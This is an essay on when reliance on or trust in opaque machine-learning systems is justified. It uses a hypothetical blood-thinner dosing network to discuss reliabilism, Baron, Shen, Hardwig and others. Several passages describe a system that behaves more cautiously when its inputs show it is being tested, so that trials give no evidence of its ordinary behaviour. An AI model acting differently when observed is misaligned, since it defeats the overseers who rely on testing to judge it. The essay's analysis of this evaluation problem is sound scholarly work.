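# Trusting systems whose reasoning cannot be followed

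## The two assumptions behind relying on reasoning nobody can follow

A system is opaque if the person relying on it cannot follow its steps from input to output, even if someone could print out every number inside it. Many computer systems that learn from data are opaque, including those that block suspicious card payments, rank search results or recommend medical treatment. People who act on the output of such a system assume both that its developers built it well and that it continues to behave as they intended. Philosophers, statisticians who study reliability and researchers in artificial intelligence have each studied what could justify these assumptions.

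Suppose a hospital buys a system that recommends the daily dose of a blood thinner. Too little of the drug leaves the patient at risk of clots, and too much can cause bleeding. The system is a neural network, a large arrangement of adjustable numbers (its parameters), which a company trained on the records of past patients. It takes in a patient's age, weight, kidney function, other medicines and latest blood tests, and outputs a dose in milligrams without any explanation.

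The doctor at the bedside knows the patient, the recommended dose and the usual range for the drug. She would catch a dose ten times too high but would probably miss one a fifth too high, because the right dose varies between patients in ways that doctors find hard to judge, which is why the hospital bought the system.

The regulator has never met the patient. He is an overseer, someone who must decide for other people whether they may rely on the system. He has a file containing the company's description of its data and the results of a trial in which doctors at several hospitals followed the system's recommendations and counted the clots and bleeds. He may also be able to run the system on cases of his own.

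The developer, here the company that designed, trained and updates the system, knows the most about it. Its engineers have the data, the training code and every parameter. They can change the patient's weight in the record and see how the dose changes. But they cannot tell from the parameters why this patient should get 6 milligrams and not 5.

### Opacity and its causes

The most widely used definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

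The definition is relative to a person and a date, so the same dosing system can be more opaque to the doctor than to the engineer, and less opaque to the doctor next year than today. It is also very strict, because not knowing even one relevant element makes the process opaque. Much therefore depends on what counts as "relevant", which Humphreys allows to vary with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. He also points out that philosophers have long disagreed over whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens inside it. The regulator faces the same question about the network, and if only the trial results matter, he does not need to know how it works.

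Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by their cause. The first arises because companies and states keep some algorithms secret, and the second because most people lack the technical skill to read an algorithm. The third comes from the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. A regulator with legal powers can make the dosing company open its files, and a hospital can hire a statistician to read them, but neither step helps with the third kind. The first two kinds correspond roughly to Humphreys's weaker notion of opacity, and the third to the stronger one.

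The reason scale should make a computation impossible for a person to follow is less obvious than it seems. In a 2004 book, Humphreys attributed all opacity in computational science to the need for speed (quoted at length in Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*). He argued that if the computation ran slowly enough, a human could in principle examine each step, and the process would become transparent.

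Trained networks don't fit that account so well. Suppose the dosing network has ten million parameters and uses each in one multiplication per recommendation. A clerk who did one multiplication a second, eight hours a day, would take about 347 days to finish a single recommendation. (For a language model with a hundred billion parameters, one word of output would take her about 9,500 years.) After the 347 days, she would have examined every step and arrived at 6 milligrams, but she would have no better idea than the doctor why it is 6. Humphreys comes close to this problem when he quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise the temperature or the turbulence in it.

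### Written programs, learned systems and an exchange in 1960

The hospital could have bought an older kind of dosing program, for which a pharmacist and a programmer write the rules. One rule might halve the dose when kidney function falls below a certain value. Someone wrote that rule for a reason, and anyone who finds it mistaken can change it.

Nobody writes such a line for a trained network. The developers choose the patient records, decide what counts as a right dose, pick the general shape of the network and start a training procedure. The parameters start at arbitrary values, so the first recommendations are worthless. The procedure compares the network's recommendation for a past patient with the dose that turned out right, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have brought the recommendation closer. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in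 those directions, then repeats this with the next record. After millions of rounds, the recommendations are close to the right doses. If the network now recommends a lower dose when kidney function is lower, that is because training on the records adjusted the parameters that way, and thousands of them may contribute to the effect. An outsider could review every choice the developers made and still not know what rules the network learned.

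The difference is one of degree. Humphreys had in mind simulations that ran on equations people wrote, and he still found them opaque. But each line of a written program at least has an author, and in 1960 people were already arguing about what happens when that is not true, or not quite true.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, used checkers programs as its main example. The simplest programs scored each possible move using fixed weights on factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a machine could clearly outplay the person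 who had programmed it. People still chose the factors and the machine set only the weights, whereas a modern network learns both. Even so, Wiener thought the technique already deprived the designer and operator of "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reached its conclusions.

The important word there is "effective". Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, come to comprehend any machine they built, but he complained that comprehension could arrive long after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to help. He concluded that people who cannot step in before a machine has acted had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He imagined a machine that learned strategy from war games, as officers do. If the rules for scoring the games departed from what the country wanted, the machine might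 win on points but sacrifice the country's survival.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known learning checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and holds that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes a jab that the excerpts omit, "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

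Samuel and Wiener were to some extent answering different questions. Samuel addressed where a machine's purposes come from, and Wiener addressed who understands what the machine is doing with them soon enough to act. Both could be right about the checkers program, since Samuel had specified how it should learn and could still lose to it without knowing what it was doing. Samuel's reply looks weak in the step from the rules for learning to the rules learned. The dosing network's developers specified the rules for learning, but the rules it learned came from those together with a great many patient records that no one had read in full. Saying that the developers "put in" the learned rules stretches the phrase a long way.

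Samuel continued to disagree with Wiener. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declared the field no threat to man. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still deplored Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He preferred Wiener's earlier statement that machines endanger people only as embodiments of human stupidities and shortcomings. That statement is less comforting than Samuel made it sound. If everything that comes out of a machine went in through its makers, anyone relying on it needs those makers to have been competent and to have wanted the right thing.

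### The design assumption

The first assumption is that the developers meant well, that they were competent, and that their training produced the system they intended.

The assumption about intention can fail even when the engineers are excellent. Suppose the dosing company earns more when patients go home early, and its managers have the engineers train the network to choose doses that shorten hospital stays but cause more bleeding in the weeks afterwards. The network does exactly what the company wants, and a trial that counts bleeds only until discharge would miss the extra bleeding.

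Now suppose the company means well but makes a mistake that a skilled colleague would have spotted. Two of the hospitals that supplied records weighed their patients in pounds, and nobody converted the figures, so a 70-kilogram patient was recorded as weighing 154 kilograms. The training procedure worked correctly but fitted the network to bad data, so the company failed only in competence.

Training can also miss its aim when the engineers have good motives and do their work well. Suppose that in the old records, doctors ordered blood tests at night mainly for patients who had begun to bleed, and those patients needed lower doses. The network then learns to recommend a lower dose whenever a test is recorded at night. This makes its recommendations more accurate across the records as a whole, so every measure the engineers look at improves. But a patient who is tested at night for no medical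 reason gets too little of the drug.

The standard real example is a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves in photographs. Durán recounts that it relied on the snow in the background and so mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. The experimenters had chosen the training photographs to produce this error, so the case is only an illustration, but it shows how a system can score well for a reason unrelated to what its makers intended.

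Whether an error counts as incompetence or a failure of training can change as developers learn more. Once developers in a field know that time stamps can mislead a network in this way, a company that forgets to check for it has been careless.

### The persistence assumption

A well-built system can still fail the hospital later. The persistence assumption is that the system in use is the one somebody assessed, and that it behaves the same way in new conditions and when nobody is observing it as it did during the assessment. This assumption also has three parts.

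The system in use may no longer be the one the regulator tested. A storage fault or an intruder could alter some of the parameters in the hospital's copy and make its figures drift, even though the developers did nothing wrong and the patients are of the usual kind. Routine updates raise the same problem. If version 3 went through the trial and the hospital now runs version 4, the trial results still apply only to version 3, though version 4 may well be better.

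The conditions can also change while the system stays the same. For example, a new antibiotic might come on the market that slows the body's breakdown of the blood thinner. Nobody in the training records or the trial had taken it, so the network would keep recommending the doses that would be right without the antibiotic.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way. According to Durán, the guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one, the value was too large to fit, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4 without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight. Durán reasonably classifies the case as a miscalculation, but the same code had worked on Ariane 4 and failed because the rocket was different. The software was also an ordinary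 written program, so this kind of failure is not limited to learned systems. Learned systems are harder to investigate after a failure, though, whereas the Ariane investigators could identify the conversion that failed.

The remaining part is about how the system behaves when nobody is checking. Suppose an ethics committee asks for extra caution with trial volunteers. In good faith, the company trains the network to recommend lower doses for any record with a study number, and nobody thinks to tell the regulator. Every patient in the regulator's trial has a study number, so he sees only the cautious doses, while ordinary patients get different ones. Nothing has gone wrong with the intention, competence or training, the network's parameters are the same in both settings, and the patients are medically alike. The ordinary doses may be right, but the trial is no evidence that they are. The same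 split could also arise by accident, if study patients in the old records happened to receive lower doses. This case deserves separate treatment from other changes of conditions because the condition that differs is the checking itself, and a larger trial of the same design would only show the regulator the same cautious doses on more patients.

These failures look much alike at the bedside, where the patient bleeds or has a clot. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complained that when a deep learning system goes wrong, its users cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed environment. Durán turns these into three classes of error. The classes cover competence, training and conditions reasonably well, but they have no obvious place for a developer with bad motives or for a system that behaves differently when tested, where there may be no error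 from the developer's point of view.

How much the doctor relies on each assumption depends on how much the assessment covered. If the trial had included every sort of patient the hospital will ever see, it would hardly matter who built the network or why, provided that its behaviour persisted. No trial is that complete, so with a patient unlike any in the trial, the doctor relies on the assumption that sensible people built the network with care. Philosophers disagree about whether to rely on that assumption. Computational reliabilists look mainly to methods and a record of performance, while others hold that any real trust is trust in the designers.

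### Reliance and trust

So far the doctor has only *relied* on the system, acting on the expectation that it will perform. Trust involves an "extra factor", and *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys proposals for what it might be, including goodwill and commitment. A rough test is how people react to failure. Someone whose car won't start is disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the car or expect an apology from it. Both reactions make sense when a friend gives away a secret. Patients rely on a doctor's training and also trust her to act in their interest.

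People can trust someone without good reason. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely took her for a competent professional because they did not know she was unqualified.

Some of the accounts in the survey leave out feelings and morals, and treat trust in an AI system as relying on it without monitoring it. This sense probably matters most on the ward. In the first month, the doctor works out every dose herself and compares it with the recommendation. After a year in which the two have nearly always agreed, she signs without looking. She may have no opinion about the company's goodwill, and the system may not have changed. But if a storage fault or a new antibiotic makes the recommended doses wrong, an error she would have had a fair chance of noticing in the first month can now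 continue for weeks before anyone sees it.

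## The view that a tested record is enough

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a good enough record justifies relying on an opaque system, even if nobody understands how it works. On this view, if a doctor and a dosing system have nearly always agreed for a year, she may be doing nothing wrong when she signs for every dose without looking.

Supporters of this view start from how much people already rely on things they cannot follow. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades while researchers still dispute how it steadies mood. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives other examples. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. A patient with a new pacemaker checks her pulse by hand at first and gradually stops. Someone can sensibly bet on a chess player with good past results even if he could not follow her explanation of a single move. Physicists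 have also relied on Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeating a calculation many times with random numbers. According to a Crooked Timber post (2026) that compares these simulations with neural networks, physicists used some that were impossible to follow in practice.

Doctors and patients often care less about how a model works than about whether it has been adequately tested and behaves reliably, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. Understanding how a model works would not remove all doubt either. Peters (2024) points out in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists who generalise from observed cases can always be wrong, even when no computer is involved.

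### Reliabilism

The theory behind this view is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The best-known version is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. A woman who recognises her brother across the street in daylight is justified in believing he is there, because eyesight is usually right under those conditions. She needn't know how the brain processes images. A man who guesses that his brother is in town isn't justified, even if he is right, because such guesses are usually wrong.

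Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations. They read Humphreys's definition of opacity as being about justification, so that a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step of its justification. If justified belief required that, almost nobody would be justified in believing the result of a large simulation. They compare this problem with one in mathematics, where people make claims about all the natural numbers though no one can go through them one at a time. Mathematicians rely instead on general methods such as induction, which means proving a claim for the first number and then proving that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

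The comparison is limited because mathematical induction covers every number, while a record of tests covers only the cases tested. Something else has to support the expectation that the next result will be right too. Durán and Formanek name four sources of support. Developers can check the program against its specification and its results against the world, and they can test whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change. They can also draw on the history of successes and failures with the same methods, and on expert knowledge.

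Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this theory, computational reliabilism, to machine learning. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to give mostly true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up, where "true" means good enough for the purpose at hand. A dosing system that has been used only on adults may have a flawless record and still have a propensity to overdose children, which matters if the hospital has a children's ward. Durán therefore treats a record as evidence of reliability and asks for other evidence too.

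### Durán's indicators and the dosing system

He calls this evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts it into three kinds: technical performance, fit with scientific practice, and acceptance by the communities that scrutinise the results.

Technical performance includes how the developers collected and cleaned the data, how they chose the network's general shape and how they tested it. For the dosing system, the regulator would ask how often the recommendations came close to the right dose for patients whose records the company had kept out of training, whether anyone had checked the units in the weight column, and what the system does when a blood test is missing. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were often cryptic, and it had no backup safety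 mechanism for when the software failed.

Durán uses a 2016 case to argue that good technical performance is not enough. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal, using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no criminal convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with the labels shuffled at random. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had first found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But that need not be a difference between criminals and other people. Durán objects that criminality is a social category, which depends on laws and circumstances, and that the network's two labels had no connection with established research on crime. He adds that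 developers can raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

The face classifier lacked one indicator, fit with scientific practice. Durán contrasts the classifier with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical research for existing drugs and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. BenevolentAI used a structured map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, so researchers could relate its output to what they already knew. In the dosing case, pharmacologists would expect the dose to fall as kidney function falls, provided that the kidneys clear this drug, but they would know of no reason for it to depend on the hour of a blood test. They can check whether the dose depends on either factor without looking inside the system, by changing that entry in a patient's record and running the system again. However, they will find a dependence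 on the hour only if someone thinks to change it.

Social acceptance comes from replication, testing and debate by people other than the developers. After the BenevolentAI team proposed baricitinib, other researchers warned that it could weaken some patients' defences against viruses such as herpes. The team largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. For the dosing system, doctors at other hospitals would publish their own counts of clots and bleeds and argue about which patients should not get its doses.

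Durán also describes a model that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for a patient. It rated people with asthma as low risk, which matched the records. But patients in the records had received different care depending on their medical background, while doctors had assumed that the model compared patients under the same care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of the rating might have taken away the care that kept their risk low. The model's accuracy on past records did not reveal this danger.

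These indicators require much more than a record. Durán calls his theory externalist because it doesn't depend on tracing how the algorithm reached its output, but an outsider who can only run the dosing system cannot see how the company cleaned its data, so the regulator needs the company's files. Durán also admits that he has not worked out how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. They conflict in the dosing case, where keeping the hour of the blood test makes the system more accurate on the old records, but removing it makes the system more consistent with pharmacology. Most doctors would probably remove it, but the theory provides no rule for doing so.

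### Baron's argument and the replies to it

Sam Baron, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) against the common claim that people can trust an AI system only if someone can explain it. He went through the steps of his argument in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on the Philosopher's Zone.

Baron begins with reliance. It makes sense to rely on a diagnostic system if it is accurate and stays accurate across different patients and countries, and testers can measure both by comparing its outputs with the diseases patients turn out to have. He imagines someone finding an alien device that recommends recipes. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, but it keeps recommending dishes that the finder likes. Baron thinks that after enough good recommendations, the finder can reasonably rely on it.

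Baron then considers what people might add to reliance to get trust. In what he calls the moderate kinds of trust, people add something themselves. They may stop questioning the system, or give it authority to decide for them, as they do when they grant a lawyer power of attorney. A long record of good performance can make either step reasonable. In the strong kinds, people expect something of the one they trust. Someone who trusts a friend to look after his cat may expect the friend to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. That expectation is reasonable only if he has some understanding of why the friend acts, so Baron grants that strong trust requires explanation.

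But Baron thinks it is a mistake to place strong trust in current AI systems, whether or not anyone can explain them, because they lack the kind of mind that goodwill and moral commitment require. That leaves only reliance and the moderate kinds of trust, and neither requires an explanation. He allows that explanations make it easier to rely on a system, and that a society might be morally healthier if it insisted on systems it could understand, even if some efficiency were lost.

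The example of the alien device makes the case for relying on a tested record look easier than it is. The finder tastes every dish the device recommends, so he learns at once when a recommendation is bad, and a bad dinner does him little harm. If a dosing system recommends a fifth too much blood thinner, the patient may bleed three weeks later or not at all, and the doctor may never connect the bleed with the dose. A year of agreeing with the system therefore doesn't show her whether its doses were right.

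Ning Fan disagreed with Baron in the same journal, in a reply titled *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good reason to expect future cases to go as past ones did. Fan holds that such a system is not a proper object of trust because it is opaque. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

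Anyone who infers that the next thousand doses will be right because the last thousand were must assume that the next patients resemble the last in every way that affects the network's output. They could read the older, written dosing program to find out which factors mattered, but they can't do this with the network, and the factors may include something no doctor would think of, such as the hour of a test. That gives Fan's side some support. But doctors had a similar problem with lithium, and they dealt with it by studying varied patients and collecting reports of side effects, without waiting for anyone to explain the mechanism.

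Thomas Mitchell, also writing in that journal in 2025, defends a smaller claim. He accepts that people cannot reliably predict a modern system's conclusions or easily examine them afterwards, and that there are reasons for caution. He argues only that opacity should not *entirely* prevent trust. Someone could agree with him and still refuse to trust the dosing system, perhaps because the trial was too small or the company had misled regulators before.

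### Shen's ladder of access

Shen, who works on machine learning at the biotechnology company Genentech, turns the view into something close to a procedure. He treats an AI system as a function that takes in data and returns data, and he thinks talk of trust is incomplete until someone specifies what the system is supposed to do. He calls that specification a contract. It states the range of cases, the measures to apply and what counts as success. A contract for the dosing system might cover all adults on the ward over the next year and count fewer than two serious bleeds or clots per hundred patients as success. How far the system deserves trust is then a probability,

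P(S = 1 | B),

where S is 1 if the system fulfils the contract and 0 if it doesn't, and B is all the available evidence about its behaviour.

Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. Some certificates come from running the system on new cases and some from its design. For example, certain network designs provably ignore the order of their inputs, so a developer who uses one knows that reordering a patient's list of medicines cannot change the dose. Shen would grade this evidence high on correctness but low on relevance, since it has little bearing on which patients will bleed. He thinks the most powerful evidence comes from running the system on cases drawn from the contract. Where testers cannot get such cases, they have to infer the system's performance from other cases.

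He then asks how much access to the system a person needs in order to judge it, and distinguishes four levels.

| Level | What the person can do | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she does not know the system exists | A patient whose doctor never mentions it |
| 1 | See some inputs and outputs, with limited ability to run the system | The doctor, who gets one recommendation per patient |
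| 2 | Run the system at will on any case, without understanding its workings | A regulator with a copy of his own |
| 3 | Run the system at will and also understand how it reaches its outputs | Nobody at present, including the engineers who can print out every parameter |

Shen claims that level 2 is sufficient and necessary for judging whether to trust a system. Its sufficiency nearly follows from his definitions, because a contract concerns only behaviour, and someone who can run the system on any case can measure any behaviour. To show that level 2 is necessary, he argues that inspection alone becomes inadequate as systems grow more complex. Programmers test code they have already read, and drugs must go through trials even when good theory supports them. His title overstates this argument, since in the text he grants that understanding alone can be enough for simple systems and claims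 only that level 2 is necessary for many real problems.

The harder problem is that the regulator can run the dosing system as often as he likes without learning whether its doses are right. Suppose a patient's record has 20 entries with 20 possible values each. That makes about 10²⁶ possible patients, and at a million runs a second the regulator would need more than three trillion years to try them all. He would then have 10²⁶ recommendations and no record of clots or bleeds to check them against. Shen concedes that the effort can be enormous in practice, that understanding a system can save a great deal of data, and that it helps where nobody can state the contract exactly.

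Shen also relies on the fact that a program always gives the same output for the same input, as long as the tester fixes any random numbers it uses. But a deterministic network can still behave differently when nobody is checking. The study number in a trial patient's record is part of the input, so the network can give trial patients more cautious doses than other patients. The doctor at level 1 cannot test for this. A regulator at level 2 can delete the study number and run the same patient again, but must first suspect that the number matters.

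### Opaque weapons

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) applies the view to war. He builds on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people deciding whether to trust someone may ask whether that person is capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. Capability and reliability make up what they call performance trust, and sincerity and ethics make up moral trust. The difference matters for weapons because a system might find and hit enemy vehicles every time, yet take no account of civilians nearby.

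Wood imagines an opaque military system that is tested in many conditions and always works as its designers intended. The tests would show that it is capable, and each further condition it worked in would strengthen the case that it is reliable. If it also held back whenever the target was unclear or the expected harm to civilians was high, Wood thinks people could reasonably judge it ethical, though he admits that the word is awkward to apply to a machine. These judgments cover everything on Malle and Ullman's list except sincerity. He adds that humans are opaque too, yet people trust each other.

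The example assumes much of what a tester would want to find out. Nobody can test a system in every condition of a war, and an enemy has good reason to look for the conditions the testers missed. Systems with different underlying aims could also produce the same record of restraint.

Wood relies on more than the test record. He accepts that nobody can use an opaque system with complete confidence, and he proposes that soldiers treat such systems as handlers treat working dogs. A handler learns to sense when her dog is likely to misbehave, often without being able to say how she knows, and she remains responsible for letting it off the leash. Familiarity partly substitutes for understanding here, although Wood notes that pet owners aren't always the best at predicting what their animals will do. The analogy is also weaker for systems that developers update, because version 4 of a targeting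 system may behave quite differently from version 3, while a dog changes little from month to month.

### Who certifies the indicators?

A reliabilist can hold that the doctor's belief in the 6-milligram dose is justified if the system is reliable, even if she can't prove that it is. This doesn't help the regulator, who has to give other people reasons for relying on the system. He needs to know that it is reliable, and he depends on whoever supplies the indicators to find out. Much of the information about data and training comes from the company. If he accepts its description, his confidence rests on the company's honesty and competence, which brings back the design assumption. An independent laboratory could repeat the tests, but then he needs grounds for relying on the laboratory.

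Durán's answer is, in effect, that the scientific community argues over results and corrects its mistakes. That worked fairly well for baricitinib, because researchers could test the drug without knowing anything about BenevolentAI. It works less well when the developer controls access to the system, or when the harm comes before the debate. Even a healthy debate might not satisfy Koskinen, who argues that scientists can rely on AI but not trust it, because it cannot take responsibility as a colleague can. Koskinen also argues that AI's opacity makes this reliance blind.

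### From one task to many

Suppose the dosing system gets the dose right for 951 out of 1,000 patients. It is right for 891 of the 900 patients with healthy kidneys, or 99 per cent, but for only 60 of the 100 with failing kidneys. When a patient with failing kidneys gets her dose, the process that produced it can be described as either 95 per cent or 60 per cent reliable. Epistemologists call this the generality problem for reliabilism. Any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and how reliable the process is depends on which description one picks. The 60 per cent figure is clearly the better guide for this patient, but a regulator can use it only if someone has counted her group separately.

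Durán recognises part of the problem when he says that an algorithm may be only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors judged best. Shen says developers of early medical models made the mistake of concluding from good results at one hospital that a model would do well at another.

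The problem is worse for a general-purpose system, such as a language model that drafts letters, writes programs and answers questions about drugs. Shen warns that performance on one task can have little bearing on performance on another. Testers could build a separate record for each task, but users keep finding new tasks, which have no record. Regulators could approve a language model only for stated uses, as they do drugs. That would fit Shen's idea of a contract, but much of what people do with the model would fall outside the approval.

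Comparisons with instruments and experts are also less helpful than they first appear. Duede argues that deep learning systems share features with both, but that belief in their reliability cannot be reduced to the kind of belief people have in either. He asks what could justify scientists in relying on these systems, rather than whether they can be justified. Durán's own example of an instrument, the microscope, shows part of the difficulty. People trust a microscope partly because its makers use the laws of optics to build and calibrate it. The developers of the dosing network have no comparable theory for predicting what it will recommend for a new patient.

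People also trust human experts for reasons other than a tested record. A pharmacologist, for example, has passed examinations and has a reputation to lose. A language model may pass the same examinations, but examiners choose their questions on the assumption that someone who can answer them can also do many other things. That assumption is based on long experience with people, and there is much less experience with language models.

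### What a record can cover

Baron and Shen ask for little direct evidence on the design assumption. They care little how skilled the developers were if the system does well on the cases that matter, and mistakes in the data or training should show up as bad results. This works only for results that someone measures. The system that a company trained to shorten hospital stays would still pass a trial that stopped counting bleeds at discharge. Durán addresses competence more directly by asking how the developers handled data and testing, but he says less about their motives. Shen treats the motives of whoever deploys a system as a separate problem of trust between people. He points out that countries may be confident that another country's nuclear weapons work without trusting that country to use them well.

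Relying on the persistence assumption requires repeated testing. Durán requires developers to maintain a system as carefully as they build it, and he accepts that its reliability can lapse. Shen's contracts can specify a new hospital or next year's patients. The regulator can therefore respond to an update or a new antibiotic by testing again, but between tests he still has to assume that nothing important has changed.

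The comparison with drugs is weakest for behaviour that depends on whether anyone is checking. Whether a patient has a study number affects the dosing network's recommendation but not the chemistry of a tablet.

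## The view that trust must rest on the people responsible

The engineers at the dosing company know that they trained the network to be cautious with study patients. The regulator could find this out by asking them, but whether he should believe their answers depends on their honesty, their competence and what they stand to gain. He can't learn any of that by running the network.

Some philosophers think people can rely on an AI system but can trust only the people and institutions that built it and vouch for it.

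### Believing on someone else's evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to do it for all.

He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a patient has good reasons to believe that her cardiologist has good reasons to believe a drug prevents clots, then she has good reasons to believe it too, even if she couldn't follow the studies. But her reasons only support trusting the cardiologist's judgment, and add nothing to the evidence that the drug works. So however many people pass a claim along, someone in the chain must have evidence for the claim itself.

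Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

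Hardwig accepts that thinking for oneself is therefore sometimes irrational. A layperson can object to an expert's view, but only the expert and his colleagues can tell whether the objection is a good one. Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments. The regulator cannot repeat the company's work, so the company's motives are an important part of his evidence.

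In the hospital, Hardwig's chain doesn't lead to anyone who knows why the dose is 6 milligrams. The doctor believes that dose is right for her patient because the regulator approved the system, and the regulator relied on the engineers. But the engineers have evidence only that the network's doses are usually close to right. So even if the doctor trusts them, she still has to make the same inference reliabilists make, from the network's record to this patient's dose.

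### Trust in the designers

In *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, Sutrop (2019) complains that the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI ignore the difference between trust and reliance. According to Durán and Pozzi, Sutrop holds that people who talk about trust in AI are really talking about trust or distrust in those who develop, deploy and use it.

One argument for this position, which Durán and Pozzi attribute to Hatherley, is that trust involves a judgment about how someone *ought* to behave, and a network has no duties. They also discuss Bryson, who worries that companies would use the idea of a trustworthy machine to avoid responsibility. After a fatal bleed, the dosing company could tell the family that the AI had made a mistake and ignore its own decision to sell it.

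*(E)-Trust and Its Function* gives a different reason, based on what trust is for. Trust helps people who are vulnerable to others, so it matters whether those others can respond to being trusted. A nurse who learns that a patient is counting on her has a new reason to come back and check on him. The paper allows that animals and institutions could respond to trust too, but holds that narrow AI systems cannot. It recommends placing trust in those who can respond to it and be held responsible.

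Philip Nickel's account, which Durán and Pozzi also summarise, gives the system a larger role. When a doctor lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, she gives it what Nickel calls discretionary authority, a limited power to settle a question she might otherwise settle herself. She expects the system to work as it should, given its purpose. That expectation is partly moral, but the designers are the ones obliged to meet it, and she trusts them "through the AI application".

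In practice, Nickel's and Sutrop's views are close. Both would blame the dosing company if it sold a badly tested network. Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel's trust in the system seems to amount to trust in its makers. But Nickel also thinks handing over authority matters morally in itself. This applies to the doctor who has stopped checking doses, because her patients had entrusted that judgment to her.

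Durán and Pozzi's other objection, which applies to both accounts, is that developers cannot always foresee what a learned system will do. The engineers may have been unable to predict a harmful dose, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to say what they did wrong. They may have tested too few kinds of patient, or told the hospital that they understood the system better than they did. The doctor who trusts them is then trusting them to be careful and open about what they don't know.

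Other philosophers reply that machines have enough agency for people to trust them directly. Durán and Pozzi's survey describes how Starke and colleagues use the example of the Berlin key, which a tenant cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps to enforce a rule, so they count it as an agent in a minimal sense and extend the idea to AI. But someone designed the key to make tenants lock the door, and a tenant who objected to the rule would complain to the landlord.

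### Performance, process and purpose

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See sorted the bases of people's trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether people are using it for that.

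Purpose matches the part of the design assumption about intention. A network trained to shorten hospital stays even if more patients bleed later fails the purpose criterion, however well it performs by the company's own measure. Process matches the part about competence and training. The regulator can judge how the company built the network, for example by asking who checked the units in the weight column, even though he can't judge how it calculates a dose.

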